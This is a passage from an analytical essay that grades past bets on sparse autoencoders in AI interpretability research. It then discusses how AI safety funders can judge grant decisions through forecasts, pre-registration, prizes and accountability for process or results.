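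Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 directions, they matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Retraining the SAEs on some chat data closed only about half the gap.

The linear probe was almost perfect, so SAEs had no room to beat it, but the team would have counted coming close as a success. It is hard to say why the test went badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE might lose. Or the SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because when the team gave a linear probe the SAE's version of the activations, its AUC barely fell on familiar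 prompts but fell by 0.048 on new ones.

SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. Early on, a direction for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this, which also improved the linear probe's training data. Smith and colleagues think they might never have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, though Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems with a simpler method.

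The team gave up SAE research for more reasons than this one test. Other groups had reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer them, and most of the successes involved narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses shouldn't have been so hard to find. They also said that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. These claims can both be right. Suppose someone gave SAEs a 20% chance of transforming interpretability, and thought each failure was 0.7 times as likely if SAEs would do so as if they wouldn't. One failure would lower the 20% to about 15%, but five independent ones would lower it to about 4%. Real failures aren't fully independent, since several groups used the same SAEs, so five of them should lower it to somewhere between 4% and 15%.

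Sam Marks objected that the probing test concerns interpretability in general more than SAEs, which weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. If a plain classifier is enough for the job, a researcher has less need to understand the model's internals by any method. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, and wrote that they were now a lot more confused about whether an optimal SAE should win such a test. But the objection doesn't account for SAEs' failures at steering and removing knowledge, or for the information they lost.

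### A test against random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether SAEs find a model's real concepts at all, whereas the tests described so far measured whether SAEs were useful. The paper first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Conjecture's 2022 test had used only twice as many directions as dimensions, which made the problem much easier than the one SAEs face in real models.

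Korznikov and colleagues trained four modern types of SAE on these data. When some concepts were common and others rare, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which most researchers would have considered fairly good. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all for common concepts. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. When every concept was equally common, the other three found almost none, but TopK found 99.9%, so the problem was solvable.

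The team then trained SAEs on real models while preventing parts of them from learning. In one version, every direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The resulting SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on common tests:

| Test | Normal SAE | SAE kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a single direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
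| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions kept "near random" can still learn a lot. The rule allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for training to supply 36% of its squared length. When the team fixed the directions completely, the score for rebuilding activations fell to 0.58 and fact editing got clearly worse, while probing results hardly changed. Training therefore improves SAEs, but much of the improvement barely shows up in several popular tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

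Their findings cast doubt on the value of work done in 2024 to raise these scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *SAEBench* that most earlier work measured progress with metrics of unclear practical relevance.

### How the answer changed with the date

Supporters of SAEs could point to continuing uses after March 2025. The blogger agarriga, who called the mood an overcorrection, cites Anthropic's work on circuits, the chains of steps by which a model reaches an answer. An imperfect SAE is still usable for some purposes, because researchers can add a term for whatever it fails to explain. If that term matters for a particular answer, they know not to trust the SAE's account of it. But agarriga also says that SAEs didn't help with his own research, and much of his case rests on improvements that nobody has made yet.

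Google also kept building SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2*, released in 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). The release combines SAEs with transcoders, which are related networks that imitate what a layer computes. This is consistent with the March 2025 announcement, in which the team said SAEs would stay in its toolkit.

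Bhalla, Fel and colleagues reported in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that SAEs were still widely used in April 2026. They examined a different weakness. Many concepts seem to lie along curves or surfaces instead of single directions, and an SAE tends to break such a shape into many straight pieces. The time of year, for instance, might form a loop. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire groups the pieces to recover the whole shape, and reports clear success on Llama 3.1 8B. But it doesn't consider this the most efficient approach and is developing other architectures.

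Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise is still the best evidence for SAEs from model audits, even though plain semantic search also did well. SAEs seem most useful when people don't know what they are looking for, and least useful when they have labelled examples of it.

Someone who judged the large bets of 2024 by their results would have reached different verdicts at different times:

| Date | What the judge would have seen |
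|---|---|
| May 2024 | Readable directions in a commercial model, but hardly any comparison with simpler methods |
| October 2024 | SAEs slightly ahead of the baselines at detecting biology-related misuse |
| March 2025 | SAEs behind simple probes on many tasks, and Google DeepMind moving on |
| April 2026 | SAEs still widely used, with known weaknesses |
| October 2026 | Garg's evidence that larger SAEs keep many features of smaller ones |

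None of this changes what Anthropic's team knew in early 2024.

### When someone could first have run the tests

The Google DeepMind team has said that, in hindsight, it should have tested SAEs on practical tasks sooner. Whether the delay was a mistake at the time depends on when such a test became feasible and whether anyone had reason to run it.

A small test was possible by late 2023. Soon after the first papers on sparse autoencoders in language models, *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)* used publicly available SAEs for two small models to try to classify film reviews. The models were weak, though, so a supporter could reasonably have expected larger SAEs on better models to do more.

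A stronger test needed SAEs for a capable model. Anthropic had them by May 2024, and outsiders got them with Gemma Scope that August. Google DeepMind could have run such a test before building all of Gemma Scope, by training a few SAEs and comparing them with linear probes. Both of the 2025 probing studies relied mainly on a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues report that storing the activations from one site in one layer of that model took about 100 tebibytes, compared with 17 pebibytes for all the sites and layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A trial at one site would therefore have needed about 0.6% of that storage.

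How much would the earlier tests have changed anyone's mind? Here is an example with invented numbers, starting again from a 20% chance that SAEs would transform interpretability:

| Test | Chance of passing if SAEs would transform the field | Chance of passing if they wouldn't | Chance left after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, late 2023 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Capable model, mid-2024 | 70% | 20% | 9% |

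A failure in 2023 would have justified caution but not stopping. By mid-2024, a failure would have considerably weakened the case for a very large investment.

People also had reason to think of the test. Casper had asked for comparisons with competing methods since early 2023 and repeated the request in May 2024, when he noted that others had been making the point for most of a decade. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had proposed testing SAEs on specific tasks. Templeton and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their training objective was getting at what they cared about. Linear probes were an obvious baseline. The better measure was visible enough in early 2024 that putting off a practical test until after a project as large as Gemma Scope was a mistake at the time, regardless of how the test turned out.

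The mistake probably lasted months rather than years. A good test became feasible in the first half of 2024 for a company that could train its own SAEs, and the clear negative results came out in early 2025. For Google DeepMind, the gap between the two was at most about a year of one team's work, and some of that work would have been worthwhile anyway.

### Grading the decision to scale up

Anthropic's decision to try SAEs on a commercial model was a good one. Whether the method would work at that size was the largest open question in late 2023, and few organisations outside Anthropic could have answered it. If the method had failed, most of the reasons for studying SAEs in small models would have disappeared. The team also limited the cost by working on a single layer. It did not run a fuller comparison with probes, which weakened the project but was not a reason against doing it.

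Gemma Scope is harder to judge. The team used a lot of computing power on a method with no proven practical use, and they could have run a smaller trial first. But much of the project's value didn't depend on SAEs succeeding. It let outside researchers study SAEs on capable models and look for faults as well as applications, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. Anyone planning the release in early 2024 could have foreseen this benefit, so it counts in favour of the decision whatever the studies found.

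On balance, releasing a public set of SAEs was defensible, but it would have been better to run a practical test before building all of it. A trial on one layer would have taken few resources and could have led to a smaller release. A supporter could fairly defend the size of the release, though not the decision to skip the trial, on the grounds that outsiders would still have wanted SAEs for every layer. Tracing how a model reaches an answer requires following its computation from layer to layer.

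### Grading the decisions to continue

In the autumn of 2024, people deciding whether to keep working on SAEs had mixed evidence. SAEs had helped remove a gender bias from a classifier and had done well on some narrow steering tasks. They had done worse than simpler approaches in two other studies, one on removing knowledge about bioweapons and one on separating facts about geography. Continuing was reasonable for someone who planned to find out which tasks SAEs were good for.

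Inventing another type of SAE and judging it by how well it reconstructed activations was a weaker bet. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them within about three months in the middle of 2024. They found a slight but statistically insignificant upward trend in probing performance across the eight. The later inventors couldn't have known that result, but they could see how many others were working on the same problem, and that Lieberum and colleagues had written in August 2024 that there was no agreed way to tell whether an SAE was good.

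This is also the best available evidence for Smith and colleagues' suspicion that the field had over-invested. The fifth team to work on a problem usually adds much less than the first, and the later architectures seem to have helped little with practical tasks. They did bring some other improvements; for example, Smith and colleagues praised Matryoshka SAEs, the last of the eight, for reducing the problem of directions that stay inactive when their concept is present. "Over-invested" therefore seems fair for work on architectures in 2024, but less clearly right for work on applications, where the field had arguably done too little.

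The number of people working on SAEs is weak evidence of how promising they looked to independent judges. In agarriga's account, SAEs became popular largely because of Nanda's enthusiasm and the many young researchers he was mentoring. A newcomer whose experienced mentor recommended SAEs could have been sensible to work on them, even if too many people in the field were doing so.

By March 2025, a general hope that SAEs would transform interpretability was no longer enough to justify a large new project. Google DeepMind's team had other promising directions and was right to change course. Narrower projects could still be good bets. Smith and colleagues suggested choosing a known fault, working out its cause, and checking whether a change had fixed it. They also thought SAEs could help people investigate strange model behaviour with no known cause.

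## How funders and researchers can grade their bets

One failed long shot is very weak evidence about the judgment of the person who chose it. But funders make many bets, and a long run of results can show how well they choose. They can also grade a decision before anyone knows the result, which a critic looking back at 2022 can't do.

### What many bets show

Suppose a funder makes independent bets that each have a 10% chance of success. The chance that ten such bets all fail is 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so ten failures in a row are unremarkable. For thirty bets, the chance is only 4%. A funder whose thirty bets have all failed was either very unlucky or wrong about the 10% chance of success.

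Ten results are still enough to change a judge's opinion of the person choosing the bets. Suppose 100 people make only good bets and 100 make only bad ones, with ten independent bets each and the earlier failure rates of 80% for good bets and 95% for bad ones.

| Successes in ten bets | Good choosers | Bad choosers | Chance that the person chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 60 | 15% |
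| One | 27 | 32 | 46% |
| Two | 30 | 7 | 80% |
| Three or more | 32 | 1 | 97% |

If ten of someone's bets all fail, the chance that they choose well drops from 50% to about 15%, but if one of the ten succeeds, it drops only to 46%. On average, a judge needs roughly 20 bets to become 95% sure that a good chooser is good, and roughly 30 to become 95% sure that a bad one is bad.

Few researchers make 20 independent bets in a career, but a large funder can make that many in a month or two. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) counts 226 public AI safety grants in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It estimates their value at $400 million and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. Individual grantmakers have shorter records. Manifund, a platform that gives grantmaking budgets to experts called regrantors, lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, or about 15 each.

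But bets on the same method aren't independent. Suppose ten grants all rely on a method with a 20% chance of working. If it works, each grant has a 50% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all ten fail is 80%, compared with 35% if they were independent. Adding twenty more grants for the same method would hardly change the 80% figure.

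A statistical rule of thumb treats *n* bets whose results have a correlation of *r* as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent bets. The correlation in this example is 0.44, so the ten grants count as about two independent bets, and fifty would count as only 2.2. Dozens of projects were part of the 2024 boom in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but most shared the premise that SAE directions match a model's concepts, and several used the same public SAEs. If a funder backed ten of these projects and all of them disappointed, that record is closer to two failures than to ten, and ten successes would likewise deserve credit for only about two good choices.

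### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy based much of its giving on the idea that a few large successes can make up for many failures. In a 2016 post, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the organization was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) event, he described ten big bets of which nine fail and one does well enough to make the whole set worthwhile. But if each bet has a 10% chance of success, a funder needs 29 independent bets for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

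Karnofsky called this approach hits-based giving and admitted that it can look like overconfidence to outsiders. To tell the two apart, he suggested checking, for example, whether funders state their doubts and whether they have worked to understand the case against their own idea. A judge can check both without waiting for the result. But he wrote that staff shouldn't expect to justify every grant fully in public, because that expectation might lead them to avoid ideas that are hard to explain to outsiders. Published reasons therefore don't fully explain why the organisation made a grant. The internal write-up that staff prepare before a decision is better evidence.

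To support the approach, Karnofsky pointed to famous successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the crop research behind the Green Revolution. He acknowledged that survivorship bias might be a problem, because it wasn't clear how many projects had failed for each success. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often such bets succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

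### Reviews of past grants

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents six early successes as proof that its AI safety programme works. In 2023, its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new interpretability group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that its early stake has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than its total regranting budget of $5.2 million.

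This calculation measures how much another funder later gave, not what the research achieved. It also gives Manifund credit for growth that might have happened anyway. In an earlier review for Manifund, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding, but several months later. A list of successes is also hard to interpret without the total number of bets. Manifund has backed 201 projects, so even if it had chosen badly and only 5% had succeeded, it would have about ten successes to choose from.

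Richardson sometimes separates the decision from its result, for example by citing a regrantor's own comment as the reason a grant was probably a good bet at the time. Another grant funded a survey of AI safety research that attracted less attention than the previous year's edition. Richardson found this slightly disappointing, but would have endorsed the grant even knowing the outcome in advance. Whether a funder would still endorse a grant knowing its outcome is a demanding test, and the wrong one for a long shot. Nobody would knowingly fund a project that was going to produce nothing, so every complete failure would fail the test, however good the odds had been.

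Reviewing every grant in a round avoids picking only the successes. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covers 23 grants worth about $804,000 from a fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
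| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

The last row makes the total hard to interpret. Sempere relied mostly on short internet searches and at first took a lack of visible output as a bad sign. When he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Between 48% and 74% of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, depending on how the six unclear ones turned out. Those expectations are uncertain too, because Sempere sometimes found the funders' published reasoning opaque.

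Sempere suggested that a success rate of 30–40% might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk, but judging this also requires some idea of what the successes were worth. He kept most of the individual grades private, partly because he thought that most grantees had taken risky bets with high expected value and that a bad public review might lead others to treat them poorly.

*ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to grade about $3 million of grants in many fields. The blogger was most ambivalent about the science grants. Many scientists had published papers, but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed as a result. He was more impressed by the lobbying groups, but wondered whether lobbyists were just better than scientists at sounding successful. A funder can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding at the start what would count as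 a useful change.

### The record to write at the start

The table shows what a funder might write down for an invented grant before sending any money.

| Entry | What the funder writes on 15 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pay two researchers $80,000 now and $120,000 in July to develop a new method for finding hidden flaws in language models |
| Alternatives | Spend $200,000 on a benchmark with a 70% chance of being worth $400,000, or keep the money |
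| Probabilities | 80% that the team finishes a first test by 30 June 2025; 60% that the method finds at least three of ten planted flaws in that test; 20% that by 31 January 2026 it finds at least two more of ten new flaws than the baseline does |
| Baseline | An experienced researcher who questions the model directly for the same number of hours |
| Finding that would end the work | The method finds fewer than three flaws in the first test |

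Suppose the funder values beating the baseline at $1.5 million. The average return is then $300,000 (20% of $1.5 million), and the average cost is $152,000, because the second payment is only 60% likely. After costs, the grant is worth $148,000 on average, compared with $80,000 for the benchmark. A later critic can dispute these numbers, but not what the funder believed or which options it considered.

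Open Philanthropy has kept part of such a record for years. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016 to state the predictions implicit in their decisions. The form includes a probability, a prediction and a date, with room for a later score. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, across all the organisation's causes. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false.

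The stated probabilities were mostly close to how often the events happened. The clearest exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than always saying 50%. This is far worse than Casper's 0.022, but his questions may have been much easier, so we can't use the two scores to rank the forecasters.

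The modest score came mainly from low resolution, meaning staff gave fairly similar probabilities to events that happened and events that didn't. Prieto reports that staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. He also warns that they usually scored their own forecasts, and might choose easy questions or settle unclear cases in their own favour.

Good calibration doesn't show that the grants were good. One forecast gave a 60% chance that a grantee would hire certain staff within a few months, and another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. A funder could predict both outcomes perfectly and still support useless research. For an interpretability grant, at least one forecast should be about performance against the baseline.

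GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes another practical problem, which is that some forecasts can't be scored on time. GiveWell, which mainly recommends grants for health programmes in poor countries, had results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. Its staff were slightly too optimistic about likely events and slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones. They couldn't score some forecasts on schedule because the forecasts were about analyses GiveWell hadn't yet done. They also found that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. A record should therefore say who will collect the evidence and when.

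A forecast also needs to be worded precisely enough to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to be judged for accuracy. A forecast of "significant progress on interpretability by 2030" would have the same problem.

A funder should also estimate what would happen without the grant. In FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an AI forecaster did this for 18 AI safety proposals open in July 2026. It estimated the chance that influential outsiders would make documented use of each project's new work by the end of 2028. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, the estimate was 21% with no donation and 31% with full funding. For Timaeus it rose only from 46% to 49%, so even if Timaeus succeeds, a donation may have made little difference.

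These estimates are cheap but uncertain. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports that all 54 scenarios cost $57 in total. FutureSearch sells the forecasting tool, and the forecasts won't resolve until the end of 2028. The company also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For one project, Claude Code estimated a 28% chance of success without a donation, while FutureSearch's own forecaster had estimated 11%.

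Use by other researchers is also a poor substitute for comparison with a baseline. In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. Both went on to build tools widely used in the field, including Bloom's software library for SAEs. These grants were small and had a visible effect. But a 2024 forecast that other researchers would adopt a new SAE tool could easily have come true even if SAEs were no better than linear probes at anything.

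### A grade sheet with three marks

Suppose the team in the invented grant finishes its first test on time and finds four of the ten planted flaws, so the funder makes the second payment. At the end of September, another group reports that an experienced researcher questioning similar models directly can find most flaws of this kind. The team carries on with its plan and doesn't run its own comparison until January. Its method then finds five of ten new flaws, while the baseline finds seven.

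| What the funder is grading | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The decision in January 2025 | Good | The value estimate was reasonable, the alternative was worse, and a first test limited the cost. But the first test should have included the baseline. |
| The response to new evidence | Poor | The September report was a strong reason to run the comparison at once. Waiting four months used up about $69,000. |
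| The result by January 2026 | Poor | The method did worse than the baseline. |

An overall grade of "poor" would hide that the funder should make more decisions like the first one, and that the team's clearest mistake was the delay. If the method had instead found nine flaws in January, only the third mark should change, because the team would still have been wrong to wait.

The second mark can also reward people for stopping. One neuroscientist with an ACX grant found that his project was harder than expected and would need more work than the programme could realistically fund. He moved on to something else and returned the money. He would get a poor mark for the result but a very good one for his response.

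Someone who didn't back the grant should give the first grade soon after the decision, using only the record. Graders who don't know the result are easy to find at that point, because nobody knows it yet.

Some scientific journals already work this way. For a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect their data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This prevents reviewers from scoring identical methods lower because the result was null, as Emerson's reviewers did. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since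 researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure about.

The format suits tests better than exploratory research. Anthropic could hardly have specified in 2022 what a dictionary of features should contain. But a comparison between SAE probes and linear probes needs only datasets, baselines and a scoring rule, and a team could submit its choices for review before training anything.

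### Paying for results

Some people would rather skip the first two marks and pay only for the third. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues for paying for AI safety research after it is done, an approach often called retroactive funding. Applicants know things about their own prospects that they can't easily prove to a funder, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge without convincing anyone first.

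Suppose each project costs $100,000 and a success earns a $500,000 prize. Someone whose bets succeed 20% of the time earns $100,000 per project on average and breaks even, while someone who succeeds 5% of the time earns $25,000, for a net loss of $75,000. Over many projects, the prize rewards good judgment, although the funder never sees anyone's reasons. An articulate applicant with a poor idea can win a grant, but would find it much harder to win a prize for a result that anyone can check.

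But many results in alignment research are hard to check. Delaney is pessimistic about writing precise conditions for a prize in alignment science, and warns that people will exploit badly written ones. A jury could decide instead, but contestants could then try to impress the jury, which would remove some of the advantage. Prizes also give researchers a reason to keep early results and failed attempts to themselves. With SAEs, this would have hurt other teams, who learned a great deal from published failures. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures.

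Researchers also need money before they have a result. In the example, even a researcher who chooses well gets nothing 80% of the time if they have only one project, and many people can't afford that. Delaney proposes combining prizes with ordinary grants.

The date of judgment matters too, as the changing verdicts on SAEs showed. Delaney cites their decline as a reason not to tie a prize to a particular interpretability method. A commenter on the post suggested a "rolling hindsight" prize, with juries judging each year's contributions ten times over the following decade. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most that year to make things go well. Covering ten years of contributions would cost $1 billion. A method that looked excellent after one year and poor after three would win only some of the money.

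A milder version rewards the people who choose grants. *Lightcone Commons*, a funding platform launched in 2026, lets funders give individual grantors a budget to spend immediately. It encourages funders to increase that budget if the grantor's grants are later judged highly impactful. This is sensible for grantors with long records. But one success in ten independent bets barely changes the chance that someone is a good chooser, so it is no reason to increase their budget. In Baron and Hershey's card game, many students changed their minds about a partner after only two draws.

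### Accountability for process or for results

Grading decisions has its own risk, which is that people who must justify their reasoning may learn to produce good justifications instead of good decisions. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out.

Most researchers in this area long preferred process accountability, because laboratory studies suggested that pressure for results made people cling to failing projects and think less carefully. Later results were mixed. In three studies, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgments on simple tasks but had no advantage on more complex ones. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von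 Helversen (2023), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no effect on accuracy or strategy use.

In the most relevant experiment, which lasted ten months, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). Participants could answer up to 137 questions on world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy (outcome accountability) did better than those held accountable for following good forecasting practice (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. But process accountability helped people share knowledge that improved other forecasters' accuracy. Combining the two led to better forecasts than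 process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments, including this one, and found no overall difference. Outcome accountability did better on the six complex tasks (by 0.48 standard deviations) and process accountability on the three simple ones (by 0.96), though results varied widely within both sets of tasks. The paper also lists identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, and the listed sizes don't add up to its stated total of 1,080 people, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

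A research funder may wait three years for one ambiguous answer, while the forecasters had dozens of questions to learn from within a year. This makes it harder to judge funders' staff by results, even though the complexity of choosing research seems to favour doing so. Funders can partly close this gap by making forecasts about their grants. A funder who makes five scorable forecasts on each of 30 grants will have 150 results to learn from, many of them long before anyone knows whether the research succeeded. Forecasts about the same grant aren't independent, so together they count as fewer than 150 trials, but in most cases still many more than 30. The funder can then hold staff to account for the accuracy of their forecasts and the quality of their reasons, without punishing them for a long shot that failed.

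### When the failures continue

The strongest worry about grading the process is that a team could spend ten years on projects that produce nothing and still get a good mark for every decision. Chang and colleagues note that people who follow standard practice can defend poor results by saying they did all they could.

But a grader who uses all the available evidence can't keep giving good marks after repeated failures, because those failures are part of the evidence for the next decision. Suppose the person choosing bets is equally likely to be good or bad at it, with success rates of 20% and 5%. The first bet then has a 12.5% chance of success. If a success is worth ten times the cost of a bet, the bet needs a 10% chance to break even, so it is worth making. Each independent failure makes it more likely that the person is bad at choosing, and after five in a row the next bet has only a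 9.5% chance. The first five bets were still good decisions, but a funder who makes the sixth on the same terms has made a bad one, even if it succeeds.

Stated probabilities also make it harder to keep excusing failures as long shots. If someone gives every project a 20% chance of success and those forecasts are right, ten independent projects will all fail about 11% of the time, but thirty will all fail only about 0.1% of the time. After thirty straight failures, calling them long shots no longer justifies the forecasts, which should have been much lower. A funder also has reason to stop much sooner if several projects failed for lack of the same easy check than if each ran into a different surprise.

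Stopping after the first failure would also be a mistake because it would discourage exploration. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso modelled a worker who can either repeat a familiar method or explore a new one. Exploring often fails at first, so a worker who loses pay for early failures will stick to what is familiar. The best contract for encouraging exploration therefore tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success.

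*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for long periods and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had shorter review cycles and more predefined goals. The Hughes scientists produced 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, and 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The institute chose its scientists for their promise rather than at random, so selection may still explain part of the difference.

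Even the Hughes scientists had to pass a review to keep their funding. A funder can protect a new research programme similarly by promising three years of support regardless of early results, and writing down on the first day what the team must show to receive a fourth year.
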